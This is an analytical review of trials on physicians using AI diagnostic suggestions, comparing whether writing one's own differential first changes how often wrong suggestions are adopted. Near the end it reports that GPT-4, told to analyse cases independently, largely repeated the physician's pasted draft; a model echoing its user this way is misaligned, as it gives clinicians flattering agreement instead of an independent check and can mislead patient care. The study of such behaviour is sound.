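Rates that sound like *a* and *b* can have different denominators. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* reports that specialists corrected 35 to 47 percent of all their wrong first diagnoses, counting those where the AI was also wrong. It also defines a "misleading rate" as a share of all right first diagnoses, or B + C. For physicians who write first, that rate would be 1.3 percent in the strong-model example and 5.3 percent in the weaker-model example, although *b* is 0.20 in both.

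Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed collected a first answer, which gives *a* and *b* directly. For a model-first group, researchers can estimate them from a comparison group that works without the model. If a share *p* of the comparison group is right about a case, then, under the simple formula's assumptions:

- when the model is right, *a* = (final accuracy − *p*) / (1 − *p*)
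- when the model is wrong, *b* = 1 − (final accuracy / *p*)

For the meal experiment, the second formula gives a *b* of about 0.84 without forcing and 0.45 with it. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* gave physicians AI advice before a first diagnosis, after it, or not at all, and these groups are suitable for the same calculation.

A trial that could settle the dispute would have to report:

- B, M, C and D, based on diagnoses that physicians made without the model and the model made without a physician's draft
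- *a* and *b* in each order, with the number of patients behind each
- whether the model's accuracy changed once it had read the draft, since *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a physician's differential may alter what the model recommends
- how accurate physicians' written drafts were, compared with the diagnoses of physicians who worked without the model and didn't have to write a differential
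- how often physicians abandoned a right answer that the model shared, and how often they corrected an error when the model was also wrong, separating cases in which both had made the same mistake
- what information physicians gathered in each order, if the trial let them question or examine patients
- how much harm patients would suffer from each harmful switch and each missed correction

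## How often physicians adopt wrong suggestions

The most that writing first can do against wrong suggestions is prevent every switch from a physician's right answer to a model's wrong one. The number of these switches is *b* × C, where *b* is the share of wrong suggestions that physicians adopt and C is the number of patients whom only the physician would have diagnosed correctly. Researchers have studied these switches using both errors they planted and mistakes the models made themselves.

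### Planted errors in Pakistan

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They reported it that year in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Forty-four physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and checking its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use ordinary references and, if they chose, read ChatGPT's recommendations for each case. The researchers gave half of the physicians error-free recommendations and inserted errors in three of the six for the other half.

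Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal loss of the nerve cells that control the muscles. It cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, that was not in the case. A physician who gave up myasthenia gravis for ALS would show automation bias in the strict sense, because the case included the antibody result.

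Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the other, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). Accuracy of the leading diagnosis is easier to interpret than the reasoning score. The trial's pre-registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a reasoning score built like the one in Goh's trial, so a physician could lose points in several boxes for one wrong diagnosis.

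These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the flawed vignettes was twice the average, at 28 points for reasoning and about 37 for the leading diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among those who read a wrong recommendation. But a physician who caught one error might also have stopped trusting the sound recommendations, so some of the loss may have occurred on the other three vignettes.

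### Harm from errors or loss of good advice

The comparison group in this trial had good advice on every case, so the gap between the groups combines two effects. Some physicians with flawed recommendations may have given up a right answer, which is the harm that writing first is supposed to prevent. Others may have only missed out on help. Suppose a physician would never have thought of myasthenia gravis unaided. This physician gets the case right with the error-free recommendation, because ChatGPT named the disease, and gets it wrong with the flawed one without having given up a right answer.

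Another trial by the same group gives a rough idea of how much the missing help might matter. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that 58 physicians reviewed six vignettes, and those with a language model averaged 71.4 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6 percent for those with conventional resources alone. The preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, reports that these physicians had also trained in AI. If good advice adds 29 points per case, losing it on half the cases would lower the average by about 14 points. That would account for the whole gap in the planted-error trial, even if the wrong suggestions did no harm.

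This probably overstates the value of the missing advice. If the flawed recommendations affected only the three vignettes they appeared in, physicians still averaged about 62 percent on those vignettes, well above 42.6 percent. Either those vignettes were easier than the ones in the other trial, so physicians needed less help, or the flawed recommendations were still partly useful.

A third group with the same vignettes and references but no ChatGPT would have made it possible to measure the harm from errors and the value of good advice separately. On the three flawed vignettes, the harm would be the difference between this group and the physicians given wrong recommendations, and the value would be the difference between this group and the physicians given error-free ones.

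The mammogram experiment with planted errors has the same weakness, since its large drops in accuracy are also measured from performance with correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

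Studies that include an unaided baseline have found smaller losses. On cases where an AI system was inaccurate, clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time when they worked alone and 50 percent of the time when they saw the system's output. Bihorac describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell 11.3 points from baseline when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. Neither study used a language model, whose written reasons might make a wrong answer more or less convincing.

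Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who developed their four-zone framework in response to Qazi's trial, object to the interpretation on different grounds. They point out that wrong information from a human consultant would also lower physicians' scores. If so, the trial confirms that bad advice misleads people but doesn't show that physicians defer more to machines than to colleagues. Testing for that would require a different extra group that read the same flawed text under the name of a specialist colleague.

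This is a good objection to the label "automation bias", but it matters less to the woman with myasthenia gravis, who gets the wrong treatment whether the wrong suggestion came from a model or a consultant. The comparison with a consultant is also imperfect, because a language model can produce the result of a test that nobody performed. A neurologist who mentions an electromyogram has usually seen one, so a physician has some reason to trust the result.

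Qazi's trial also doesn't show whether writing a differential first would have helped, because physicians could read the recommendations whenever they liked. The same team's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, avoided the problem of unequal advice by giving all 72 physicians ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations with errors in three of six vignettes. One group also saw warning cues about how accurate each recommendation was likely to be, and it scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Some of the loss from planted errors therefore looks avoidable, though the cues may also have raised scores by encouraging physicians to accept correct recommendations.

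### Displayed and hidden suggestions in Spain

The Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues has a better baseline. Its 13 physicians each held 20 spoken consultations on cases the researchers chose for their difficulty. The software generated suggestions in all 260 consultations but displayed them in only 140. Physicians could not use other references in either condition. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the software.

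The suggestions helped overall. After adjustment, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.3 percent of consultations without suggestions and 74.6 percent with them, though the true gain could plausibly be between 2.7 and 22.6 percentage points. Their first-ranked diagnosis was right in 48 percent of consultations without suggestions and 57 percent with them, but this difference could be due to chance.

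The software's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations in which physicians could see it, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (57 percent). The software was also wrong in 47 consultations in which its suggestions were hidden, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of those (40 percent). Most of the 29 matches would therefore probably have happened anyway, so 57 percent is not the rate at which physicians adopted wrong suggestions. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a plausible range from 3 points fewer matches when the suggestions were visible to 37 points more, so the trial did not establish that showing the suggestions made any difference.

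There are good reasons to expect a physician and a program to make the same mistake independently. This software's only input was the conversation, so it lacked any finding that the physician had failed to ask about. A model trained largely on medical text written by people may also absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests.

According to the published counts, when the software's suggestion was right, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82 percent) if they could see it and 47 of 73 (64 percent) if they could not. When suggestions were visible, matches were therefore about 18 points more common for right suggestions and 16 points more common for wrong ones. In this small sample, physicians seem to have moved towards the software about equally in both cases, and to have been more accurate overall with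 the suggestions visible because the software was right more often than wrong.

A physician who matched a wrong suggestion might have made a different mistake without it, so counting these matches doesn't show how often physicians lost a right answer. Physicians' first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations with visible suggestions and 61 with hidden ones. Subtracting the matches with right suggestions leaves 6 and 14. If all of these came from consultations in which the software was wrong, physicians were right in 6 of 51 such consultations (12 percent) when its suggestions were visible and 14 of 47 (30 percent) when they were hidden. The formula for comparison groups then gives a rough estimate of about 0.6 for *b*.

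That estimate depends on only 20 correct diagnoses and does not account for which physician saw which patient. The two sets of consultations may also differ, because when physicians could see the software, it prompted them to ask questions, and the answers could change its suggestions.

Cusacovich and colleagues also looked at whether the effect varied with case difficulty. Seeing the suggestions was associated with a 44-point gain in top-three accuracy on the hardest quarter of cases and a 7.7-point loss on the easiest quarter (plausible range 0.6 to 16.3). The loss on easy cases is consistent with wrong suggestions doing the most harm where physicians would have been right without help.

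But the researchers counted a case as easy if unassisted physicians in the same trial usually got it right, and each case had only about three unassisted attempts. If three physicians happened to solve a moderately difficult case, it would count as easy, and the next few physicians would probably do worse on it with or without software. The same effect would exaggerate the gain on hard cases. Cusacovich and colleagues treat both results as ideas for further study.

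### Accepting half of the wrong recommendations

In an online pilot, participants often accepted wrong advice even when they had just learned that the advice was unreliable. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid survey panel. Each participant read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected each recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and gained or lost ten points.

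Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, about 16 percent. Participants in a group with a 45-second limit recorded no decision 50 times, and the researchers counted these as rejections. Leaving them out raises the first figure to 52 percent and lowers the second to 13 percent.

Feedback did not obviously make participants more careful. After four correct recommendations, the fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41 percent) accepted it. Participants later accepted 51 percent of the other wrong recommendations, although those cases may have been harder to judge. They rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than in correct ones, so they seem to have sensed some difference in quality. Choudhury and colleagues caution that the lower ratings do not mean individual participants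 recognised an error and accepted it anyway.

The 50 percent figure does not estimate *b* for physicians. No participant gave a diagnosis before seeing the recommendation, and there was no unaided group, so we don't know how many would have been right without it. Few participants were physicians, and the researchers say they did not intend to test anyone's ability to diagnose independently. Choosing between "accept" and "reject" is also easier than producing an alternative, so rejection might be more common in the study than in practice.

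### When the model makes its own mistakes

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* gives the most complete count of how often physicians adopt a language model's natural errors. In its dermatology trial, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, many of them about diagnosis or treatment. After each answer, they saw the reply of a system built on the model Llama-4 Scout, with the sources it cited, and could change their answer. The researchers planted no errors, and their invitations did not mention that some replies were wrong.

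The published figures are detailed enough to sort all 736 decisions into the four groups used in the calculation.

| | Decisions | Physician right at first | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (B) | 473 | 473 | 467 |
| Only the model right (M) | 171 | 0 | 110 |
| Only the physician right (C) | 48 | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong (D) | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 521 | 608 |

Physicians gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the model contradicted, so *b* was 0.35, with a plausible range of about 0.22 to 0.49. The other results were close to what the simple formula assumes. Physicians abandoned only six of the 473 right answers that the model shared, and corrected none of the 44 errors on questions that the model also got wrong. The absence of corrections also suggests that a second look at a question did little by itself, although the questions that both got wrong may have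 been the hardest.

Physicians made 17 harmful switches in 736 decisions (2.3%). In the same trial, they rejected 61 correct answers from the model, more than three times as many. All of them wrote their own answer before seeing the model's. Without a group that saw the model's answer first, the trial can't show how many more harmful switches physicians might have made in that order, or how many more of the 61 correct answers they would have accepted.

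The one harmful switch among 69 initially right answers in Bentegeac's trial can't be compared directly with 17 in 48, because the denominators differ. As a share of all initially right answers, the dermatology trial's figure is 23 of 521, or 4 percent, still higher than Bentegeac's but much closer.

Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in an image, then to answer again after seeing an image-reading program's estimate. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or 7 percent, the experts changed a right answer to a wrong one. This rate is not directly comparable with the 35 percent figure, because the 560 assessments include those in which the program was right or agreed with the expert. As a share of all assisted assessments, harmful changes were more common among the pathologists than among the dermatology physicians. The pathologists made fewer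 helpful changes than harmful ones, correcting a wrong answer only 29 times.

Three of these studies allow a comparison between people with and without the advice on cases where the AI was wrong.

| Cases where the AI was wrong | Right without its advice | Right with its advice | Implied uptake of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish consultations | 30% | 12% | 61% |
| Dermatology questions | 52% | 34% | 35% |
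| Treatment decisions in *Selective Prediction* | 62% | 50% | 19% |

The drop in accuracy is fairly similar in all three, at 12 to 18 points, but the implied uptake varies widely. It is highest in Spain partly because unaided physicians solved few of those cases, so they had fewer right answers to lose. The lower figure in dermatology may not be due to writing first, because the tasks, models and physicians were all different.

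### How planted errors differ from natural ones

A trial can overstate the danger if researchers plant errors in cases that most physicians would solve, which makes C much larger than it would be in practice. Choudhury's cases, for example, were common adult illnesses that participants could understand without specialist knowledge. A model's own errors tend to occur in cases that are hard for physicians too. In the dermatology trial, the physician's first answer was also wrong in 44 of the 92 decisions that the model got wrong.

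However, physicians might catch fewer of a model's own mistakes than planted ones, because the model's own mistakes may be more plausible. The registration of Qazi's trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes its planted errors as subtle but "identifiable by trained doctors". For example, a careful reader can notice that the case contains no electromyogram. A model's own mistakes are not guaranteed to be identifiable, since every reason it gives for a wrong diagnosis may be true, as in the chest-pain case.

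Planted errors are also much more frequent, making up half of the recommendations in Qazi's flawed group and just over half in Choudhury's pilot, compared with about one in eight replies in the dermatology trial. The Spanish software was wrong in 38 percent of consultations, but those cases were selected to be difficult. A high error rate can make people wary, so physicians might check a model less carefully if it is nearly always right.

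Participants' expectations matter for the same reason. Choudhury's participants knew from the fifth case onwards that the model made mistakes, while the dermatology physicians received no feedback. Qazi's physicians had studied how to evaluate a model's output, so they might have looked harder for errors than untrained colleagues would.

The frequency of wrong suggestions, at least, can be adjusted for. If the errors affected only the flawed vignettes, Qazi's physicians lost about 37 percentage points of accuracy in their leading diagnosis on each one. With a model that was wrong about one patient in eight, as in the dermatology trial, a loss of that size would mean four to five wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. Part of that would be lost help rather than harm, and the physician would have been wrong about many of those patients anyway. The dermatology trial's own figure was 2.3 per 100.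 A more accurate model should lower the number, unless its mistakes are more convincing or physicians stop looking for them.

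## Trials that show what the order changes

In the dermatology trial, physicians who had written their own answer first still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the model contradicted. To find out whether reading the model's answer first would have changed that number, researchers have to randomly assign physicians to one order or the other.

### The randomised comparison with GPT-4

Everett and colleagues did this with a language model between December 2024 and January 2025. They recruited 39 residents and 31 fully trained physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who joined remote sessions in groups of up to five. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, the same ones Goh and colleagues used in their 2024 trial of ChatGPT.

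Physicians in the model-first arm could consult the customised GPT-4 system from the start and while they wrote their answers. Those in the clinician-first arm answered first, then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system.

The system also offered a table combining the two opinions. It listed each candidate diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the model or both had proposed it, and included a short critique. Clinician-first physicians were supposed to see the table automatically, while model-first physicians could ask for it. Both groups could then question the system before submitting their final answers. Graders scored the answers on the 19-point rubric without knowing which arm each came from.

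| | Model first | Physician writes first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who asked the system nothing further | 11% | 33% |

After adjustment for differences between cases and between physicians, physicians who read the model first scored 3.0 points higher than those who wrote first, with a plausible range from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. The two orders may therefore be equally good, or reading the model first may be several points better. Taken at face value, the range excludes an advantage of more than about two points for writing first.

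Both arms scored higher than the 75 percent that physicians scored with conventional resources, by 9.9 points in the model-first arm (4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points in the clinician-first arm (4.0 to 9.6). About 95 percent of the physicians in each arm said they would use the system in their daily work. Having to answer first apparently did not make them less willing to use it, although people who volunteer for a study of AI probably like such tools already.

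### Final diagnosis and next steps

Four of the rubric's 19 points are for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that decide what happens to the patient. The model-first arm scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (1.1 to 16), or about one extra rubric point in every three cases. The arms differed by only 0.4 percentage points (−2.0 to 2.6) on the findings for and against each diagnosis.

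This is the trial's best evidence against writing first, but it is fragile. It was one of four secondary outcomes, and its p-value of 0.026 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The test also treated every case as independent, although each physician contributed three or four. A physician who is good at choosing next steps would score higher on all of them, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published range.

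Within the clinician-first arm, scores on the same four points rose by an average of 14.9 percentage points after physicians read the model's reply. Scores improved in 52 cases, and in eight of these the physician went from no points to full marks. Scores fell in 12 cases, by one point in 11 of them and by two in the other. With the 83 unchanged cases, these counts add up to 147, one more than the number of cases in the arm. The number of answers with full marks rose from 61 to 88.

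The 12 falls show that consulting the model sometimes made an answer worse, even for physicians who had already written their own. But they can't show whether writing first kept other answers from getting worse. Physicians who consulted the model first recorded no earlier answer, so nobody can count how often they dropped a better one because of the model.

### Time and departures from the procedure

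Writing first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the 43 clinician-first physicians did not always follow the instructions. Some pasted in the vignette without their own answers, and some did not start a new conversation for each case. Everett and colleagues kept all six in the main analysis, which is the usual way to preserve the benefit of randomisation.

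Without those six, the clinician-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference rose to a statistically significant 92 seconds. The second comparison is less reliable, because physicians who skip steps may also differ in other ways. Either way, the extra time is about a minute to a minute and a half on a case that takes more than ten minutes. A physician who consults a model about four patients a day would spend about four to six more minutes a day.

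### How much the comparison can bear

Everett and colleagues planned for enough cases to detect a difference of 10 points between the arms. The result was somewhat more precise than planned, but the trial could still easily miss a difference of three points. It would have needed about five times as many cases to have a good chance of detecting one. In the invented example with a strong model, writing first led to two fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients, a loss that a trial like this could also miss.

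The published range may be too narrow because the analysis did not allow for differences between sessions. The researchers randomised whole sessions, so everyone in a group of up to five worked in the same order. This also left the arms unequal in size and somewhat different in make-up. One Boston hospital supplied 56 percent of the model-first physicians, compared with 35 percent of the others. Weekly use of generative AI was more common in the clinician-first arm (42 percent) than in the model-first arm (33 percent). If such experience helps, that imbalance would have worked against the model-first arm.

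The arms differed in more than their order. The synthesis was optional in the model-first arm, and the system failed to display it in 10 percent of the clinician-first cases. Physicians in the model-first arm continued the conversation more often. In the clinician-first arm, the model usually received the physician's draft before it replied, and its list overlapped more with the draft. The three-point difference is therefore the combined effect of the order and everything that changed with it.

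The 75 percent baseline is the average score of the clinician-first physicians' own first answers. The 6.8-point gain therefore compares the same people before and after, and includes whatever they gained from looking at the case again. They also knew they could revise, so they might have put less effort into their first answers. But physicians with conventional resources in the 2024 trial, who had no model to wait for, had a median score of 74 percent on the same vignettes, which is evidence against reduced effort.

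The trial's most important limitation for the dispute over wrong suggestions is that the researchers planted no errors. GPT-4 did well on these vignettes by itself, so physicians had few chances to resist a wrong suggestion in either order. The trial mainly tested how well each order lets physicians benefit from a good model. Its results don't rule out that writing first strongly protects physicians against the model's errors.

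### Revising an answer about chest pain

In two other randomised trials, physicians answered, read a model's reply and answered again. Everyone who saw the model's advice had answered first, so neither trial tested the effect of order.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt oddly tired and a little short of breath after a walk, and whose father had had a heart attack. The physicians also saw an ECG, then answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk, where to send the patient and what treatment to give. They read a reply that GPT-4 had written in advance after each of the first two answers, and could question GPT-4 themselves after each of the other two. They could change every answer.

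The trial randomized only whether physicians saw a white male actor or a Black female actor. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent among the 25 physicians who saw the man, and from 63 to 80 percent among the 25 who saw the woman. Both groups gained about 18 percentage points, so the model's advice did not widen or narrow the gap.

Much of the improvement came in deciding what to do with the patient. Only 12 percent of physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department. Sixty-two percent chose low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days, and 26 percent would have seen the patient again in a week.

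These physicians had committed to an answer while a researcher watched, and many still changed it, unlike most of the GPs in the trials of late support. Part of the gain may have come from new information. GPT-4 had received a written description of the ECG that named a subtle abnormality, which some physicians seem to have missed in the image. Goh and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, because the patient's risk category was the same with or without the finding.

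The trial had no model-first arm, so it can't show whether physicians would have done even better by reading GPT-4's answer at the start. It also shows little about whether physicians would resist bad advice, because GPT-4 consistently and correctly recommended the emergency department in 2023. When the researchers repeated the question in May 2024, newer versions sometimes recommended the stress test instead. Most physicians had made the same mistake in their first answer, so such a reply would have confirmed it.

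### Weaker first answers in nephrology

In the nephrology trial, which had the same sequence, Bentegeac and colleagues randomised 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, to work with or without GPT-5's suggestions. In the GPT-5 group, the share of cases with the right diagnosis among the top three rose from 25.4 percent before the suggestions to 57.5 percent after them.

The group without GPT-5 was right in 37.2 percent of cases, so the GPT-5 group's first answers were about 12 points worse than those of colleagues who expected no help. Chance or differences in experience may explain part of this gap, since the median physician had practised for 10 years in the GPT-5 group and 15 in the other. Haste may be a simpler explanation. The GPT-5 group had to answer, read a suggestion and answer again, yet took no longer overall, so its members probably spent less time on their first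 answers, perhaps because they knew that help was coming.

If that is what happened, it weakens the case for writing first. The draft is supposed to record the physician's best independent judgement. A physician who treats it as a form to fill in before the real answer arrives has little reasoning of their own to weigh against the model's answer when the model is wrong. They might write "heart attack" and move on to the model's answer in a case where a physician who had worked hard on it might have written "aortic dissection".

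The gap also affects how to read before-and-after results. GPT-5 appears to have added 32 points over the group's own first answers, but the gain over physicians who worked without it was 20 points. The second figure is the fairer estimate of what a hospital would gain by introducing the model, because it compares finished work from both groups. This correction isn't possible in trials without a separate unassisted group, including the chest-pain and dermatology trials.

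### Closer agreement after writing first

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, a small study from China, compared the orders and found the opposite of what supporters of writing first would expect. Physicians worked on 82 difficult endocrinology cases with a model called PULSE. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then reviewed PULSE's output and diagnosed them again. Another group, of three junior specialists and three residents, had the output alongside the case from the start.

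The junior specialists who answered first named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 48 to 56 percent of cases, similar to the 45 to 60 percent for those who had PULSE from the start. Residents with PULSE reached a similar 49 to 62 percent, although those without it averaged only 23 percent.

The two groups differed in how closely they followed the model. PULSE's first choice was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35. The published percentages imply that each physician who answered before seeing its output ended up right in at most 3 of those 35 cases. The physicians who had the output from the start were right in 3 to 14. They also missed more of the 47 diagnoses that PULSE got right, 6 to 20 each, compared with 4 to 10 for those who answered first.

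The groups were tiny and made up of different people, so they may have differed in which cases they could solve. The procedure could also explain the difference. When the first group returned to a case, PULSE's answer was the only new thing to consider, so they probably gave it their full attention. The second group had to read a long case and the output together, and may have skimmed the output. Writing a diagnosis first does not necessarily make people sceptical if the next step is to study the model's answer.

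### Order combined with right and wrong suggestions

The trial closest to the missing comparison used photographs of skin. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomised 153 primary care physicians to see an AI system's suggestion either before or after making their own diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The suggestions came from an image classifier, a program trained to sort pictures into categories. A language model, GPT-4V, only wrote explanations, and only in one of the system's four versions.

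Each physician diagnosed 12 images and listed up to three conditions for each. On average, the suggestion was right for 9.5 images and wrong for 2.5. Everyone answered twice, so that both orders required similar effort. Physicians who answered before seeing the suggestion could revise their answer after seeing it. Those who saw the suggestion first gave an answer, then reconsidered it with the suggestion hidden.

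The two orders did not clearly differ in accuracy by the second answer. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with a plausible range from nine points in favor of one order to five in favor of the other. In a parallel experiment, 623 members of the public had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and the difference was half a point.

But Xu and colleagues also found signs of more deference when the suggestion came first. They called participants deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. Among physicians who received GPT-4V's written reasons, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher when the AI went first. They also report in the abstract that seeing the suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the suggestion was wrong. If final accuracy was still about equal, physicians who saw the suggestion first probably did a little better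 when it was right. The calculation with *a* and *b* would predict this trade-off.

For physicians, the result is weaker than the "clear evidence" that Xu and colleagues say it provides for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. The four versions of the system and two orders make eight groups of about 19 physicians each, so a difference of 19 percentage points is three or four people. The measure also does not reliably distinguish deference from difficulty. Without AI, physicians' first choice was right for only 11.5 percent of images. At that rate, about 70 to 80 percent of them would miss two or three images in a row without any help, so the measure could classify physicians as deferring to the AI when they had not.

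The same low rate limits what the trial can show about how often physicians gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong suggestions in total, but would have been right without help in only about 44 of those cases. Split across two orders and four versions of the system, those 44 cases come to five or six per group. Physicians had so few right answers to lose that another of the study's conclusions, that they were resilient to the AI's mistakes, is also in doubt.

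The researchers' advice may still be sensible. According to Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, it might work better to require users to give a hypothesis first and then have the AI point out other conditions to consider. Unlike a second opinion that ends in a verdict, this gives the physician more possibilities to check rather than a rival answer to accept or reject.

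### The missing experiment

No trial has yet combined both orders with right and wrong diagnoses from a language model. Researchers would randomise individual physicians to read the model's answer first, write their own differential first, or work without a model. For each vignette, they would prepare one right and one wrong suggestion and randomly show one of them to each physician using the model, so that right and wrong suggestions come with equally difficult cases. The wrong suggestions should be mistakes that a model has made on that case. Fixing the suggestions in advance would also prevent the model from adapting its answer to the physician's draft.

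The invented rates from the earlier calculation illustrate what such a trial might find. Suppose physicians working alone are right in 60 percent of cases, and writing first lowers *a* from 0.60 to 0.45 and *b* from 0.40 to 0.20.

| Right final diagnoses (invented) | Model first | Physician writes first |
|---|---|---|
| When the suggestion is right | 84% | 78% |
| When the suggestion is wrong | 36% | 48% |

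If half of the suggestions were wrong, as in the Pakistani group with flawed recommendations, writing first would give higher accuracy, at 63 percent versus 60. If one in eight were wrong, as in the dermatology trial, reading first would give higher accuracy, at 78 percent versus 74. The overall accuracy in such a trial would therefore depend on the error rate the researchers chose. The useful results would be the two uptake rates in each order, which a hospital could combine with its own estimates of M and C.

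Researchers should calculate those rates the same way for both orders, by comparison with the physicians who had no model. Counting how often physicians switched from their written diagnoses would be more direct, but it works only when physicians write first, and it would miss any harm from careless drafts. In the nephrology trial, for example, only one physician gave up a right answer after a wrong suggestion, but that count can't include right answers that physicians might have reached if they had worked harder before seeing GPT-5's answers.

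The trial would have to be large. With the invented rates, it would need about 265 answers in each order to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference on wrong suggestions. It would need about 670 for right suggestions, where the difference is only six points. Both numbers would be higher once the analysis accounted for each physician answering several cases. Everett's trial had 108 answers in one order and 146 in the other.

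Another group could read the case and wait for the model's suggestion without writing anything. In the meal experiment, a 30-second wait worked about as well as answering first. If the same were true of physicians, a hospital could get the benefit without asking them to write a differential.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of warning cues, already used part of this design by giving every physician both right and wrong recommendations. In a similar trial, researchers could require a random half of the physicians to submit a diagnosis before opening each recommendation.

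## Whether the model stays independent after reading the physician's draft

The calculation with *a* and *b* assumed that the model gives the same answers in both orders. That is true when researchers prepare the suggestions in advance, as they did in the nephrology trial, but it may not be when a physician pastes a draft into the chat along with the case.

Suppose the physician seeing the man with chest pain has written "heart attack, pulmonary embolism, acid reflux", although the notes include the blood pressure in both arms. A model that receives only the notes might put aortic dissection first. If it also receives the draft, it might repeat the physician's view by putting acute coronary syndrome first, and give plausible reasons for doing so.

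This problem is specific to language models. The image-reading programs in the X-ray and pathology studies produced the same output whatever the reader had written. A language model bases its reply on all the text in the conversation, including the draft. The draft remains part of that text even if the physician tells the model to ignore it.

### How often the model's list contained the draft

Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering anything the physician had written. But the researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that the model was not doing so, and the team checked a sample of cases after the trial.

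The researchers randomly picked 29 cases from each arm, 14 of one vignette and 15 of another. For the clinician-first cases, they compared the model's answer with the physician's draft. The model-first cases had no draft, so the researchers compared the model's answer with drafts that clinician-first physicians had written about the same vignette. This second comparison estimates how much the model's answer would overlap with a physician's draft it had not read. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to decide whether each item in a draft also appeared in the answer, in the same or equivalent words.

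| Share of cases in which the model's answer included everything in the draft | Clinician first | Model first |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| Next steps | 52% | 24% |

For diagnoses, that is 14 cases compared with one. The baseline for next steps may be higher because the model suggested seven steps but only five diagnoses, and because many patients need the same tests.

The analysis is exploratory. The researchers planned it after seeing the transcripts, used two of the six vignettes and did no significance test. The difference of 14 cases to 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in next steps (15 cases to 7) is borderline.

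The overlap also doesn't show that the model's answers got worse. A list of five diagnoses that includes all three of the physician's still has room for two others, one of which might be aortic dissection. The researchers did not count how often the model replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. They calculated GPT-4's standalone score from its answers in the model-first arm, so nobody graded the answers it gave after reading a draft. Those answers must have been useful, because physicians scored higher after reading them, but more independent answers might have helped more.

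### Why models agree with their users

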